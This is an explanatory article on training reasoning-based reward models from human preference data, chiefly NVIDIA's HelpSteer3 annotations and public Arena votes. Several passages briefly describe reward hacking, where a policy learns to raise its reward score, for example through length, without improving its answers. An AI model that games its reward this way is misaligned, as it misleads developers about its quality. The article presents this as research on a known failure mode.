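# Training Generative Reward Models on Human Preference Data: HelpSteer3 and Arena Votes

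## Reward models that reason before they score

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring ones. Chatbot developers use reward models late in training, when a language model can already write fluently, to make its answers clearer and more helpful. A generative reward model (GenRM) writes out its reasoning before it gives its scores. The best documented GenRMs come from the chip maker NVIDIA, which uses them to train its openly released Nemotron language models, a series that runs from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

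### From human comparisons to a reward

Developers can train some skills without a reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's answer with it, and if the policy writes code, the developer can run tests. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that such checks give a clear result without human opinion, but only where a reference answer or a specification exists.

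Open-ended chat usually has neither. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give the example of a request for an engaging story, where no program can verify the creativity, pace or plot. The same is true of advice, explanations and most letters. Two good answers may have no sentences in common, and even a factual question leaves open how much detail to give and what tone to use.

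Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a model, called the policy, on tasks without checkable answers. Developers collect prompts, generate two answers to each, and ask people which is better. They fit a reward model to these comparisons. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. People don't read most of these new answers, so the policy learns about human preference only through the reward model, including its errors. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, the policy will learn to write longer answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality does not. Developers can combine RLHF with training on checkable tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for instance, describes a separate RLHF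 stage that follows reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and on software engineering.

The conventional way to turn comparisons into a reward uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs one number $r$ per answer, and training fits these numbers so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer people prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

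Suppose answer A gets a score of 1.5 and answer B gets 0.3. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference of 1.2 into 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 people in 100 would choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the update lowers $r_A$ and raises $r_B$. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, so a score shows only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, not whether it is good.

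To build such a model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a single number. Scoring an answer then takes little compute, but the model doesn't explain its score. It also has only one pass through the network to work anything out, such as whether the arithmetic in an answer is right.

### What a generative reward model takes in and puts out

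A generative reward model keeps the ability to write text. In a hypothetical exchange, a user receives a draft of a toast for her sister's wedding and asks for a version half as long, without the joke about her sister's driving. The first candidate answer is four plain sentences with no joke. The second is better written, but it is nearly as long as the draft and still has the driving joke in its last line.

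The reward model receives the whole conversation and both answers. The prompt that Wang and colleagues published also includes guidelines that list what to consider (correctness, clarity, instruction following, relevance, level of detail) and define each score. The model first writes an analysis of each answer. For the toast, it might write that the first answer is a little flat but does both things the user asked, and that the second does neither. Then it prints its scores in a fixed format that a program can read. It gives each answer a helpfulness score, here perhaps 4 and 2, and gives the pair one ranking score, here 2.

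| Number | Helpfulness score (one answer) | Ranking score (the pair) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not helpful | First answer much better |
| 2 | Borderline unhelpful | First answer better |
| 3 | Partially helpful | First answer slightly better |
| 4 | Mostly helpful | Second answer slightly better |
| 5 | Extremely helpful | Second answer better |
| 6 | (not used) | Second answer much better |

The ranking scale has no midpoint, and the prompt instructs the model to rank one answer above the other even when their helpfulness scores are equal. Because there are only five helpfulness scores, two decent answers will often both get a 4, and then only the ranking score shows which is better.

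Reading two answers together can cause position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Liu and colleagues report that the bias varies between judges and tasks and does most harm when the answers are close in quality. Swapping the answers is an easy way to test for it. If a judge gave the toasts scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, it should give 2 and 4 and a ranking of 5 after the swap. NVIDIA trains its generative reward models on both orders of every pair. A Bradley-Terry model avoids this bias when scoring because it reads one answer at a time.

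### Where the reasoning comes from

Preference data records which answer people chose, but it rarely includes written reasoning that a model could learn to imitate. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) writes the imitation approach as a loss with two parts, one for reproducing the written reasoning and one for predicting the label given that reasoning, and notes that it requires costly annotation. The paper instead trains a helper model on about 40,500 examples that include reasons, then uses it to write justifications for a million labels that lack them.

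Reinforcement learning offers another route. The model writes whatever reasoning it likes, and only the scores at the end earn a reward. NVIDIA does this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that samples several outputs per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

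$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The update makes every token of an output, including the reasoning, more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose human annotators scored the two toasts 4 and 2 and gave the pair a ranking of 2, and the model writes four judgements whose total errors against these labels are 0, 1, 1 and 2 points. If the reward is the negative of the total error, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −2. Their mean is −1 and their standard deviation is about 0.7, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update reinforces the reasoning that led to the exact match and discourages the reasoning that led to the largest error. If all four judgements earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

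The Nemotron 3 recipe uses GRPO first to train the reward model and later to train the policy. In the first stage, the reward model outputs judgements and is rewarded for how close they are to human labels. In the second, the policy outputs answers and the finished reward model provides the reward.

### From prompted judges to reasoning models

The first judges that wrote out their evaluations were not trained for the task. In 2023, researchers began prompting strong general-purpose models, especially GPT-4, to compare answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. These judges showed position bias and favored long answers and their own writing.

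Trained versions followed in 2024, and Liu and colleagues describe three that differ in how they turn text into a score. GenRM, whose name is now used for the whole class, reasons through a mathematics solution, and its score is the probability that its next word is "Yes". CLoud writes a critique, which a separate output layer converts into a score. A third model, by Mahan and colleagues, reasons about two answers before choosing one, and its final choice is the majority vote over several attempts.

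In 2025 DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, added a step before the critique in which the model writes its own principles, the criteria it will use to judge the given prompt. RM-R1 similarly writes its own rubrics. *ConsistRM* (2026) cites another 2025 approach, Reward Reasoning Models, which learned to reason before judging without annotated reasoning and which adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the input.

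Wang and colleagues, the HelpSteer3 team at NVIDIA, adopted DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning approach. They first applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with poor results. They then switched to a reasoning model, which is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. This model had 49 billion parameters and was made by shrinking the same 70-billion-parameter Llama and then training it on reasoning tasks. With identical preference data, the smaller model scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The larger model scored 53.4%, barely above chance. This is only one pair of models, but the gap is very wide, and it fits Liu and colleagues' finding across ten models that those that solve more mathematics and coding problems are generally also better at spotting errors in other models'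 solutions.

NVIDIA has since built its reward models on large reasoning models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies grow more capable, they more often exploit a reward model's weaknesses, particularly if the reward model is smaller or less capable. NVIDIA therefore built Ultra's reward model on a copy of Ultra taken after supervised training. It also made the reward model accept principles from users, so that developers can change what it rewards without retraining it. If the finding about exploitation holds generally, developers will have to replace their reward models as policies improve.

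### What the reasoning costs

A Bradley-Terry model does the equivalent of generating one token per answer, while a generative model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before its verdict. Wang and colleagues put the difference in compute at more than a hundredfold for a single judgement. Averaging several judgements, as they did with 32 at a time, increases it further. The gap varied widely in the comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected. In one, RM-R1 generated about 900 to 1,100 tokens and the other model generated one. In another, the generative model took only about five times as long, at 92.5 seconds per thousand samples against 18.7.

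The gap in training compute is similar. On the full HelpSteer3 preference data, the Bradley-Terry model took 30 node-hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs each, and the generative model took 3,264. The generative model was the smaller of the two, so the gap would probably be wider at equal size.

A reward model that reasons before it scores has to generate many tokens during RLHF. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, each training step involves 128 prompts with 16 answers each. At one judgement per answer and a thousand tokens per judgement, that is about two million tokens of judging per step. Wang and colleagues had concluded that generative reward models were much less practical for RLHF and better suited to small evaluations. NVIDIA nevertheless was using one for RLHF before the end of the same year, arguing that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward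 hacking.

It is less certain how much of that advantage holds in practice. *RRC* (2026) compares the two kinds of model, trained on the same labels and starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. The generative model was significantly better at ranking answers, but only marginally better as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. The set-up may partly explain this. The reward was the probability of the token that named the preferred answer. These probabilities often collapse once the model has reasoned to a verdict, which makes them poor measures of how much better an answer is. NVIDIA uses the scores its models write out instead, so the result may not apply to them, but it does show that better ranking on a fixed test can bring little improvement in training.

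### What a builder has to decide

To train a reward model that reasons before it scores, NVIDIA combined HelpSteer3, whose preference portion contains more than 40,000 comparisons by commissioned annotators, with public votes from arena-human-preference-140k and a synthetic safety dataset. A company may not be allowed to use all the data it can get. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, can rule out some commercial uses of labels produced by GPT-4, and NVIDIA used only what it calls a commercially friendly subset of the arena votes.

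The two sources also measure different things. HelpSteer3 annotators follow written guidelines and have to justify each preference. Arena visitors write their own prompts and choose A, B, tie or both bad, without recording their reasons or giving a score from 1 to 5. Anyone training on both has to decide how to convert votes to the scales in the table above, and how much a vote reflects an answer's substance rather than its length or formatting.

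Developers must also choose a starting model, design the reward that trains it, and decide how to test the result. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs takes the least compute, but it can lead developers to choose the wrong model. In an experiment with 4-billion-parameter judges, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed pairs need not be the one that trains the best policy.

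## HelpSteer3: preferences from commissioned annotators

HelpSteer3 is a collection of human judgements on language models' answers. NVIDIA commissioned it from two data-labelling companies and released it in March 2025 under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits commercial use. In the preference part, annotators compared two answers to the same prompt. In the feedback part, they commented on each answer separately, and in the smaller edit part, they rewrote answers to act on the comments. Reward models learn mainly from the preference part, which NVIDIA calls HelpSteer3-Preference.

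### Prompts and answers

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The general and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) prompts come from WildChat-1M, a log of about a million conversations that ends in April 2024. The coding and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered up to April 2023. NVIDIA's previous dataset, HelpSteer2, had used ShareGPT but left out code and languages other than English, so this division avoided overlap with it.

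Two different models answered each prompt. They came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences allow commercial use, ranging from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma to NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. None is a reasoning model. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore has to apply what it learned from 2024 answers to the much better answers of current policies.

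Many prompts come from the middle of a conversation. The team did not want ChatGPT's text in the dataset, so they kept the user's messages and had models from the pool rewrite the assistant's turns. A user's follow-up may therefore not fit the text before it. For example, a user who wrote "make the second one shorter" meant the second item on ChatGPT's list, and the second item on the new list may be about something else. The team read around a hundred of these conversations before annotation began and judged the problem rare.

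### What the annotators did

Scale AI recruited the annotators for the general, STEM and code prompts, and Translated, a language services company, recruited the multilingual annotators. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. STEM annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. About 57% of the general annotators were in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom, while the largest groups of code annotators were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

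Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models, and both vendors took steps to enforce this. Without the ban, the labels might have reflected ChatGPT's preferences instead of people's.

The annotators' first step was to skip prompts that contained personal information, requested unsafe content or asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They did this regardless of the user's purpose, even when a novelist asked how a hero could build a bomb. HelpSteer3 therefore has almost no human judgements on medical questions or on how to refuse a dangerous request. NVIDIA's synthetic safety data covers some of this gap.

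For the remaining tasks, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two answers, rating the preferred one as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), with a minus sign if it was the first answer. These six options, ordered from −3 to 3, match the reward model's ranking scores from 1 to 6, so −2 corresponds to a ranking score of 2, and 1 to a ranking score of 4. Annotators could choose a seventh option, "neither response is valid", when both answers were very bad. They also justified each preference in 10 to 50 words.

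The scale has no option for a tie. NVIDIA had used the same scale for its previous dataset, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they wanted to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look for small differences. This seems to have worked reasonably well, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

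The guidelines tie the strength of a preference to the helpfulness scores. A gap of at most 1 point counts as "slightly better", 1 or 2 points as "better", and 2 or more as "much better". Correctness comes next, and annotators weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. In one example from the guidelines, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names Spain but gets both the date and the city wrong ranks above one that names England and gets both right.

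Clarity and formatting rank below correctness, but annotators can still choose "much better" for "major differences in readability and formatting", the same rating as for a fully correct answer over one with a major mistake. Length is supposed to be only a tie-breaker, with a slight preference for the shorter answer. Yet the preferred answers were longer on average in every subset, by 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for STEM, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for multilingual prompts. Preferred general answers also had about three times as many headings as the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may contain more relevant information and that formatted text looks better on the annotation platform. The averages don't separate the effects of these two factors.

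Under the code guidelines, annotators considered whether the code worked, whether it had enough comments for a reader to follow it, and whether it kept to established style conventions. If two functions both work, annotators should prefer the one with comments. This suits an assistant for professional programmers, but a code label therefore reflects more than which program is correct. These criteria probably also explain part of the large length difference in code. About 38% of the code justifications contain words about length or detail, compared with 31% of the general ones.

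Multilingual annotators penalised answers in the wrong language according to how much trouble this would cause the user. Under the guidelines, an English answer to a Chinese prompt loses 2 points for coherence, because the user probably reads English, while a Japanese answer loses 4.

### From several opinions to one label

Wang and colleagues removed a sample if any annotator had chosen "neither response is valid". For each remaining sample, they kept the three annotations that agreed most with each other. If the highest and lowest of these differed by more than 2, they removed the sample. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

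| Annotations | Three kept | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | −1.67 | Label −2 |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Label 0: released, but not used for training |
| −2, −1, 1 | −2, −1, 1 | 3 | – | Removed |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Removed |

In the first row, two of the five annotators preferred the second answer, and one of them thought it was much better. The average of all five annotations is −0.2, which would round to 0. After the filter, the sample is labeled −2, and the three remaining annotators appear to agree.

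The third row happens because the scale has no option for a tie. The options −1 and 1 are neighbours but differ by 2, so annotators who choose three neighbouring options that include both −1 and 1 fail the test, while annotators who choose 1, 2 and 3 pass.

These rules mean that every label other than 0 comes from three annotators who preferred the same answer. If three annotations fall on both sides of zero, their spread is 2 or less only when each is −1 or 1, and their average then rounds to 0. A label of 0 therefore means that the annotators disagreed slightly about which answer was better.

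Wang and colleagues left these samples out when they trained reward models, but anyone who downloads the dataset must decide how to handle them. The loading script in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* logs a warning and uses the first answer as both the chosen and the rejected one. A loss that depends on the difference between the two answers then has zero gradient, so the sample uses compute without training the model.

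### How well the annotators agreed

The released preference data has 40,476 samples. The code subset covers 14 programming languages, with Python at 38%, and the multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages, with Chinese at 30%. No sample combines the two, as a coding question in Korean would.

| Subset | Samples | Vendor | Agreement (weighted κ) | Mean preference (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
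| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | 0.896 | 0.030 (2.042) |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | 0.894 | 0.023 (2.056) |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | 0.897 | −0.128 (1.923) |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | 0.857 | 0.042 (1.700) |
| All | 40,476 | both | 0.890 | −0.003 (1.950) |

The agreement measure is Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

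Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator chose option $i$ while another chose option $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. Because the weights are squared, a disagreement of three steps counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one step. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as strong agreement, and every subset scores above that threshold.

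But they calculated these figures after filtering out the outliers and the samples with large disagreements. For the previous dataset, which used almost the same procedure, Wang and colleagues published the figures for each stage in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The raw annotations had a κ of 0.489. Keeping the three closest annotations and removing samples with a spread above 2 raised it to 0.843, and leaving out the zeros raised it to 0.878. The raw agreement in HelpSteer3 was probably also far below 0.89. Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3's 0.890, which includes the zeros, with the earlier dataset's 0.878, which excludes them. The comparable figure is 0.843, so the improvement in HelpSteer3 is somewhat larger than they show.

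Choosing the three closest annotations raises agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people tossed coins to decide which of two answers was better, at least three would always agree. A fairer test would predict the choice of an annotator whose judgement was not used to make the label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) includes an audit of this kind, which checks whether the strength of a preference predicts agreement with a held-out annotator.

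The high κ therefore understates how often people disagree about such answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the spread rule removed 10% of the tasks, and 22% of the remaining samples had a label of 0, so about three in ten comparisons were not used to train the reward model. Many of these were presumably close calls. During RLHF, however, a reward model scores many answers from the same policy to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality. The filter makes the labels cleaner but leaves fewer close pairs in the training data, though the model will mostly see such pairs during RLHF.

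Whether this is a good trade depends on why annotators disagree. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, the paper on the feedback and edit parts, reviewed early comments and concluded that outliers tend to be mistakes, for example when one annotator finds an answer slightly helpful and four others find it perfect. By contrast, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites an analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, another open preference dataset. Pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. The two findings are compatible if lone outliers are usually wrong and more even splits usually reflect different tastes. In that case, the filter is easier to justify when it drops one annotation out of five than when it drops two that agree with each other.

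Experiments that keep the disagreement have had mixed results. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry models trained on majority votes with models trained on soft labels, which preserve how divided the annotators were. On about 20,000 HelpSteer3 samples, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, soft labels gave 79.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench and majority votes gave 77.7%. On MultiPref, majority votes did better, with 75.9% against 71.7%. But when the MultiPref models supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-vote model soon got worse because of reward hacking. The policy was small and the dataset was different, so this result is only weak evidence about HelpSteer3.

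### Position bias and the two vendors

The mean preference for the whole dataset is −0.003, which suggests that annotators did not systematically favour the first or the second answer, but it is near zero partly because the code subset leans towards the first answer and the other three lean towards the second. The code mean of −0.128 is only a fifteenth of the standard deviation, but it is about six standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be the annotators, or stronger models could have written the first answer more often. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The human bias is small compared with the position biases of 25% to 75% that Wang and colleagues cite for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

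The vendors differ more clearly in how strongly their annotators expressed a preference. The most common labels are around −2 and 2 in the three subsets from Scale AI, but labels cluster around 0 in Translated's multilingual subset, where many preferences are slight. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements. They also suggest that the ShareGPT users who wrote the multilingual prompts may have asked easier questions in languages that ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. Easier questions leave less room for one model to beat another.

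Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI's annotators also produced labels that cluster around 0 in HelpSteer2-Preference, which counts against a fixed difference between vendors. The prompts in that dataset came from ShareGPT, which supports the second explanation, but the HelpSteer3 code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels peak around −2 and 2. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or code answers may differ more in quality. Separating these causes would require both vendors to label the same pairs.

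*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset where this is partly possible. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Only 27.6% of the pairs had both agreement between the two crowdworkers and agreement between the two experts. This shows how much unfiltered labels can depend on who gives them, though it doesn't compare vendors.

Because of the vendor effect, a label of −1 on a Spanish prompt and −2 on an English one may describe the same difference in quality. A reward model trained to reproduce the labels will learn to predict weaker preferences outside English. The effect also makes the lower κ in the multilingual subset overstate how much the annotators disagreed. κ compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is smaller when the labels are close together. Judging by the standard deviations in the table, Translated's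 annotators differed from each other roughly as much as Scale AI's general annotators did.

### Earlier open preference data

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (April 2022) and the volunteer project Open Assistant (April 2023) were the first open preference datasets for general chat. Their prompts were simple, the models that answered them were weak by later standards, and there was little quality control. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from late 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. This made the labels more consistent, but GPT-4's accuracy as a judge limited their quality.

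NVIDIA's HelpSteer (November 2023) kept human annotators but gave them longer guidelines, a training course and a trial task they had to pass. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, over 9.7 points more than the same Llama model trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer. HelpSteer2-Preference added comparisons in October 2024. Skywork-Preference, released the same month, instead combined selected samples from existing datasets, with labels from both people and language models.

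Of these, only Open Assistant included languages other than English. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than four times as many samples as HelpSteer2-Preference, and over half of them come from the specialist subsets. The conversation before the final answer is also longer, averaging 2,638 characters compared with 711.

### Feedback, edits and later uses

The feedback part covers the same kinds of prompt and contains 81,642 answers, each with up to three comments. Comments are 50 to 250 words long, always in English, and begin with a fixed sentence that rates the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. These five levels correspond to the helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, so each comment also contains a score.

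For the edit part, other annotators revised 14,461 answers using the comments. Many early editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA paired some of these failed edits with good ones in another set of 3,274 samples, to train a model to tell the two apart.

Wang and colleagues first used the feedback and edits to build a system in which one model drafts an answer, a second comments on it and a third revises it. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, this system raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 85.0 to 87.0. With several drafts, more comments and a separate model to pick the best result, the score reached 92.7. In a small test with human judges, the revised answer was better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

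The comments have since been used to train reward models too. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek V3 to turn them into principles with a yes or no answer, such as "includes inline comments: no". They kept only the principles that every annotator of an answer had raised in similar terms, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million. Reward models trained on these can judge an answer by whichever principle the user chooses. NVIDIA had not released the checkboxes that annotators ticked during the preference work, such as "key information is missing", but the team obtained some of them. They used these to build PrincipleBench, a test set of 487 samples on which all three annotators agreed.

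The preference part went into training the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and researchers elsewhere use it to train policies directly. Khorasani and colleagues start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model and normally ignores how strong the preference was. Their version requires a larger gap between the two answers when the annotators' preference was stronger, and scales the result by a factor learned for each prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it won 68% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65% on 800, as judged by another reward model. It also corrects for length, so the use of preference strengths may not explain all of the improvement. Because the learned factor depends partly on the prompt's domain, it could also compensate for some of the difference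 between Scale AI's strong judgements and Translated's cautious ones.

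## Arena votes: how they are collected and who casts them

The other main source of human preferences in NVIDIA's recipe is a public website where visitors enter a prompt and choose between two anonymous models' answers. The research organisation LMSYS opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. Arena reported in 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

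Arena collects votes mainly to rank models on a leaderboard, so much of the published criticism concerns the ranking. Only some of the problems critics raise also make a vote misleading as a label for training reward models.

### From prompt to record

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor first accepts terms of use that allow the site to release the data publicly. The visitor then types a prompt on any topic, without suggestions from the site. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names.

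The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many different people to apply the same grading rubric, so visitors get no guidelines on what makes an answer better. They can also ask the medical and legal questions that HelpSteer3's annotators skipped. The site runs prompts through a moderation tool, which flagged about 3% as unsafe. It also filters out conversations that mention a model's or a company's name, because the name would reveal the answer's source.

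A visitor who can't decide after the first answers can keep chatting with both models before voting. Each model then receives its own earlier replies as context, so the two conversations differ by the time of the vote, which applies to the whole exchange. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyse about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, about 14% of which followed a conversation of more than one turn.

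### The 140k release

LMArena published arena-human-preference-140k in the summer of 2025, with votes from 17 April to 25 July of that year in its text-only arena. The number in the name is approximate. Hugging Face lists about 136,000 rows, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a record of the same dataset, counts 128,287 votes on 53 models. Each row is one vote, with these main fields:

| Field | Content |
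|---|---|
| winner | A, B, tie or both bad |
| conversation_a, conversation_b | The conversation with each model for this vote |
| full_conversation | The same, plus everything from earlier votes in the session |
| evaluation_session_id | Which continuing conversation the vote belongs to |
| evaluation_order | The position of the vote in that conversation |
| conv_metadata | Counts of tokens and formatting marks |
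| category_tag, is_code | Whether the prompt involves mathematics, creative writing, code and so on |

The prompts are in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English. In January 2024, 77% of the site's conversations were in English. About a third of the prompts are "hard prompts", a category for requests that need, for example, domain knowledge or problem-solving.

A language model assigns these categories. When LMArena replaced Llama 3 with DeepSeek V3 as its classifier, the share of prompts in the instruction-following category fell sharply, mainly because DeepSeek V3 applied the category more strictly. Training data selected by category therefore depends partly on which model classified the prompts.

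The newer answers may be the most useful part of the release for training a reward model. Unlike HelpSteer3, the release includes answers from reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are no longer the strongest models, but their answers are closer to a current policy's than HelpSteer3's are.

### What happens after the first vote

Since 27 May 2025, the site has let visitors continue a conversation after voting. It reveals the names of the two models, picks a new pair and gives them the earlier conversation as context. A vote's evaluation order is its position among the votes in a conversation, so the first vote has order 1. The highest order in LMArena's data is 118. About 70% of votes have order 1, and the rest follow an earlier vote in the same conversation.

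Suppose a visitor asks for a packing list for a week's hiking in Scotland, prefers list B, and then asks for a version that fits in a 30-litre rucksack. Two new models receive his messages and list B, as if each had written it, and he votes on their revisions.

If he had voted "tie" or "both bad", there would have been no winner to pass on, so the new model on the left would have received list A and the one on the right list B. The second vote would then have compared revisions of two different lists, and the better revision might have won only because it started from a better list. A generative reward model usually reads one conversation followed by two answers, so these records don't fit its input format. Votes that visitors cast after several turns with the same pair of models don't fit it either, and those votes can have an evaluation order of 1.

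LMArena measured the effect on the leaderboard by comparing scores calculated from first votes only with scores calculated from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the score of every Gemini model. It also clearly lowered the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually won less often on the second vote than on the first, and the inherited text seems to be at least part of the reason. The drop was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The same test on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. LMArena takes Claude's gain as a sign that it does well in long conversations. Another possible reason is that visitors who stay after the first vote ask different kinds of questions from those who leave.

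A later vote therefore also depends on how well each model continued text that another model may have written, and on a conversation in which the visitor has already voted and seen model names. When both new models received the same winning answer, this does little harm to the label, because the reward model can be given that answer too. A builder can avoid the remaining cases by keeping only single-turn votes with an evaluation order of 1, but this discards a large part of the data and most of the long conversations. LMArena counts votes of all orders on the leaderboard, but it used only first votes to describe the prompts, so that long sessions would not dominate the statistics.

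### One voter per record

| | HelpSteer3 preference sample | Arena vote |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three to five commissioned annotators | One visitor |
| Instructions | Written guidelines | None |
| Prompt | Another person's, from a ChatGPT log | The voter's own |
| Options | Six, or "neither response is valid" | A, B, tie or both bad |
| Written reason | 10 to 50 words | None |

An arena voter knows what she wanted from her prompt, which gives her one clear advantage over a commissioned annotator. If she asks for a short email to her landlord, she can tell whether the draft suits that landlord, while an annotator who reads the same prompt in a log has to guess.

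Nobody checks an arena vote, so it is like a single raw annotation in HelpSteer3 before NVIDIA compared it with the others and removed the outliers. Prompts in the arena data almost never recur across pairs of models, so there is usually no second vote to compare with the first. Voters also give no written reason, so there is no way to tell whether they chose an answer for its accuracy, tone or length.

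Evidence on the quality of the votes is mixed. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert raters. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly pointed out that their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in this result. The 52% figure is also less damning than it sounds, because if its reviewers had the same four options as the voters, two people choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time.

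A second opinion would not always help either, because two careful voters will often disagree on open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four computer science undergraduates to evaluate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated five aspects, including reasoning and writing style, for four pairs of models. Of the 20 resulting values of Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement among several people, the highest was 0.27 and five were below zero.

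### Who the voters are

Arena's *FAQ* describes its community as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose to take part, and in the log that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. That log has a coded identifier for each voter, based on the network address. The main fields of the 140k release identify the conversation but not the voter, so a builder can limit the number of votes per session but not per person.

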